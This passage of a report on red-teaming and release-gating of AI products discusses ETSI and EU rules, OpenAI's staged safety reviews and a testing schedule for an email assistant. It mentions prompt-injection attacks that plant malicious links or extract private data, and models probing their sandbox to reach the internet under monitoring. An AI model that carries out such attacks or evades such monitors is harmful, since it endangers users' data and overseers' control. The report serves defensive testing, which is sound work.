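Companies can instead set a numerical pass mark. An earlier edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* observed that the policies of xAI and Magic, unlike most others, rely heavily on benchmark scores. A score shows clearly whether a model has passed, but the developer can train the model to reach it. A maximum number of attempts, or a minimum cost for a successful attack, would measure resistance better, though the result would still depend on the testers' skill.

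The deadline can also work against safety. Testers who receive the final version four days before launch have only those four days to find problems. This is a reason to start testing earlier, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o's outside red teamers, not to go without a gate.

Continuous programmes can also have the power to shut down features or pause training. A company can decide in advance to switch off a feature if a tester extracts private data from it, and to let only a named manager switch it back on. OpenAI withdrew its long-running model from its own employees in this way. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes how OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company used the time to attack and strengthen its research environments, and kept its largest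 planned training run on hold. It later paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

Those pauses show that work can be stopped without a release gate. They are weaker evidence that a continuous programme would stop a profitable product, because pausing an internal model doesn't cut off customers. The GPT-4o update is stronger evidence of that. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version within four days of starting the release, but by then a very large number of people had used the faulty one.

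*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) observes that more frequent audits keep assurance relevant but create friction for both development and safety teams. The same is probably true of red teaming. Developers who receive 50 minor findings every week may stop reading them carefully and miss an important one.

The two arguments mostly concern different kinds of harm. A company that hosts its product, can withdraw it within minutes and expects small, reversible failures can reasonably leave more of its testing until after launch. Tests before release should be much stricter for a downloadable model, or where a failure could injure many people at once. Neither argument is a good reason to skip the other kind of testing, except where the developer has no control after release.

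### What standards and laws require

Europe's new security standard for AI, ETSI EN 304 223, combines tests before release with repeated testing afterwards. According to Woolslayer's summary, developers must test a system's security before release, and the organisations that operate it are expected to test it again before putting it into use. Organisations must also rerun evaluations on the models they use and treat a major update as effectively a new release. The standard covers behaviour under attack as well as normal operation, and encourages the use of independent testers.

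Woolslayer reasonably says this makes red teaming an ongoing responsibility, but most of the duties in the summary depend on events such as a release or an update, and the summary gives no minimum frequency. A company whose product never changed might do very little new testing while attackers improved. The triggers Woolslayer suggests for a retest are also changes to the product: new model versions, new tools and connectors, major changes to safeguards or policies, and new kinds of work by agents.

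The standard was published in late 2025, and Woolslayer expected countries to adopt it by late 2026. It is not itself a law, but regulators and customers may come to expect compliance.

European Union law puts separate duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a framework that explains how its practices fit the code of practice under the EU's AI Act and a Californian law on frontier AI. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has to reassess at least every six months whether its safety reports on its most capable models need updating. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk.

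This combines scheduled reassessments with triggered ones, which is better than using either alone. But a company can reassess a report without attacking the model again. Even if every six-monthly reassessment included a red-team exercise with a 50 per cent chance of finding a new fault, the formula gives a mean delay of 273 days. Reassessing every six months is reasonable for reviewing evidence but much too slow as the only search for new attacks.

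The duties also don't apply to everyone. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the legal definitions depend on how much computing power went into a model. A small company that builds an email assistant on somebody else's model is unlikely to meet the threshold, even though the fault may be in the company's own tools and filters.

In Britain, testing before release still depends on developers' cooperation, because AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. AISI has since published results for GPT-6.2 Astra, so it evidently still tests some new models. But a government can't rely on testing before release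 if developers can refuse it.

In October 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* observed that risks now emerge earlier, during development. The institute offered to help developers establish practices that could later become formal standards, and said that it did not seek to impose requirements. Voluntary practices can change faster than law, which is useful when models change every few months, but the companies most likely to skip a test are also free to ignore the advice.

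### OpenAI's three stages

Most large developers already have some kind of gate in their written policies. METR earlier counted 12 company policies with measures to reduce risk at deployment and nine with capability thresholds. Among the policies discussed here, OpenAI's now describes the most detailed combination of gates and continuous checks. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The table draws on that article and the account in 日本時事新聞.

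| Stage | Tests before the stage begins or during it | Checks that continue |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Teams of OpenAI's own models try to escape the isolated environment or reach the internet | Monitors cover all activity by frontier models, and reaching the internet pauses the work |
| Use by employees | Staff test whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions, partly by replaying records of earlier coding work | Monitors cover all use of frontier models and look especially for data leaving the company |
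| Release | OpenAI runs more safety tests and automated attacks, reviews alerts from internal use, and brings in outside testers for its most capable models | Agents and people investigate misuse, including activity spread over several accounts |

A model needs a separate check before employees use it because it can then reach the internet, the company's internal chat and its source code. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk. A later check, before release, addresses the possibility that outside users will deliberately try to make the model cause harm.

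OpenAI had already gone further for its most dangerous models. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development if a model reaches the "Critical" level, whether or not the company plans to release it. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach that level. With suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

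Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that industries such as aviation use. OpenAI describes safety cases as something to aim for, because large models are harder to analyse than aircraft.

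The pauses and delays suggest that these rules have some effect. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. However, this account relies on OpenAI's own description of its work. Delaying a model is also different from refusing to release it, and outsiders can't tell how close any model came to being cancelled.

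### A schedule for the email assistant

A small company can use the same combination without three stages or a board committee. The schedule below is for the assistant with a rented language model, a link filter and access to customers' mail. The numbers are reasonable starting points and don't come from a standard.

| What triggers the round | What the company does | What blocks release |
|---|---|---|
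| Any change to the code | Run the unit tests | Any failure |
| Any change to the model, its instructions or the filter | Run the 300-email benchmark, every saved attack in four wordings, and the check for missed deadlines | A saved attack works again, or the assistant misses more deadlines than the requirement allows |
| A new model version, tool or source of data, or a major change to the filter | Add a week of red teaming by someone who didn't build the change | The tester gets a working malicious link into a summary within 20 emails, or gets private data out at all, and can repeat it |
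| Every week | Run an automated attacker that writes new emails to a test account | The same failures block the next release, and the company switches off the affected feature |
| Every three months, even if nothing has changed | Have a person attack the product using recent methods and customers' complaints | The same as for the weekly round |
| A real incident or a credible outside report | Reproduce the failure within one working day and search for related ones | The feature stays off until the repair survives a fresh attack |

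A developer that rents a model should use a fixed version if the supplier offers one, and treat any move to a new version as a trigger for further testing. If the supplier can change the model without notice, the developer should run the benchmark every night, because a sudden change in the score would at least show that something had happened.

The weekly and quarterly rounds are suited to finding different faults. If the automated attacker has a 20 per cent chance of finding a certain kind of fault each week, the mean delay is about 32 days. It may never find a fault that requires an understanding of how customers behave, such as a false telephone number in a convincing message from a bank. The quarterly tester may find it, but with a 50 per cent chance per round, the mean delay is 137 days. Customers therefore need an easy way to report suspicious summaries in the meantime.

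A clean benchmark result should never be enough to lift a block on a release. If a tester has shown twice that an email can extract private data, 300 safe answers don't contradict the finding. An awkward summary or a single missed deadline shouldn't hold up a release unless the product breaks its written requirement. If such faults blocked releases anyway, staff would soon look for ways around the release check.

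The company should name one person who can lift a block, preferably not the manager responsible for the launch date. That person should record the reason, the temporary protection and the date by which the developers must repair the fault. If the fault is not repaired by then, the feature turns off automatically, so the company cannot leave the fault in place indefinitely by promising to test later.

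If the assistant keeps failing the 20-email test, the company can change the product, for instance by removing all links, instead of lowering the standard. The company would still need to test the other attacks.

The gate should also apply before employees connect a new version to their own mailboxes. A trial in those mailboxes can leak real data, so the first trials should use invented mail in an account that can't send anything outside the company.
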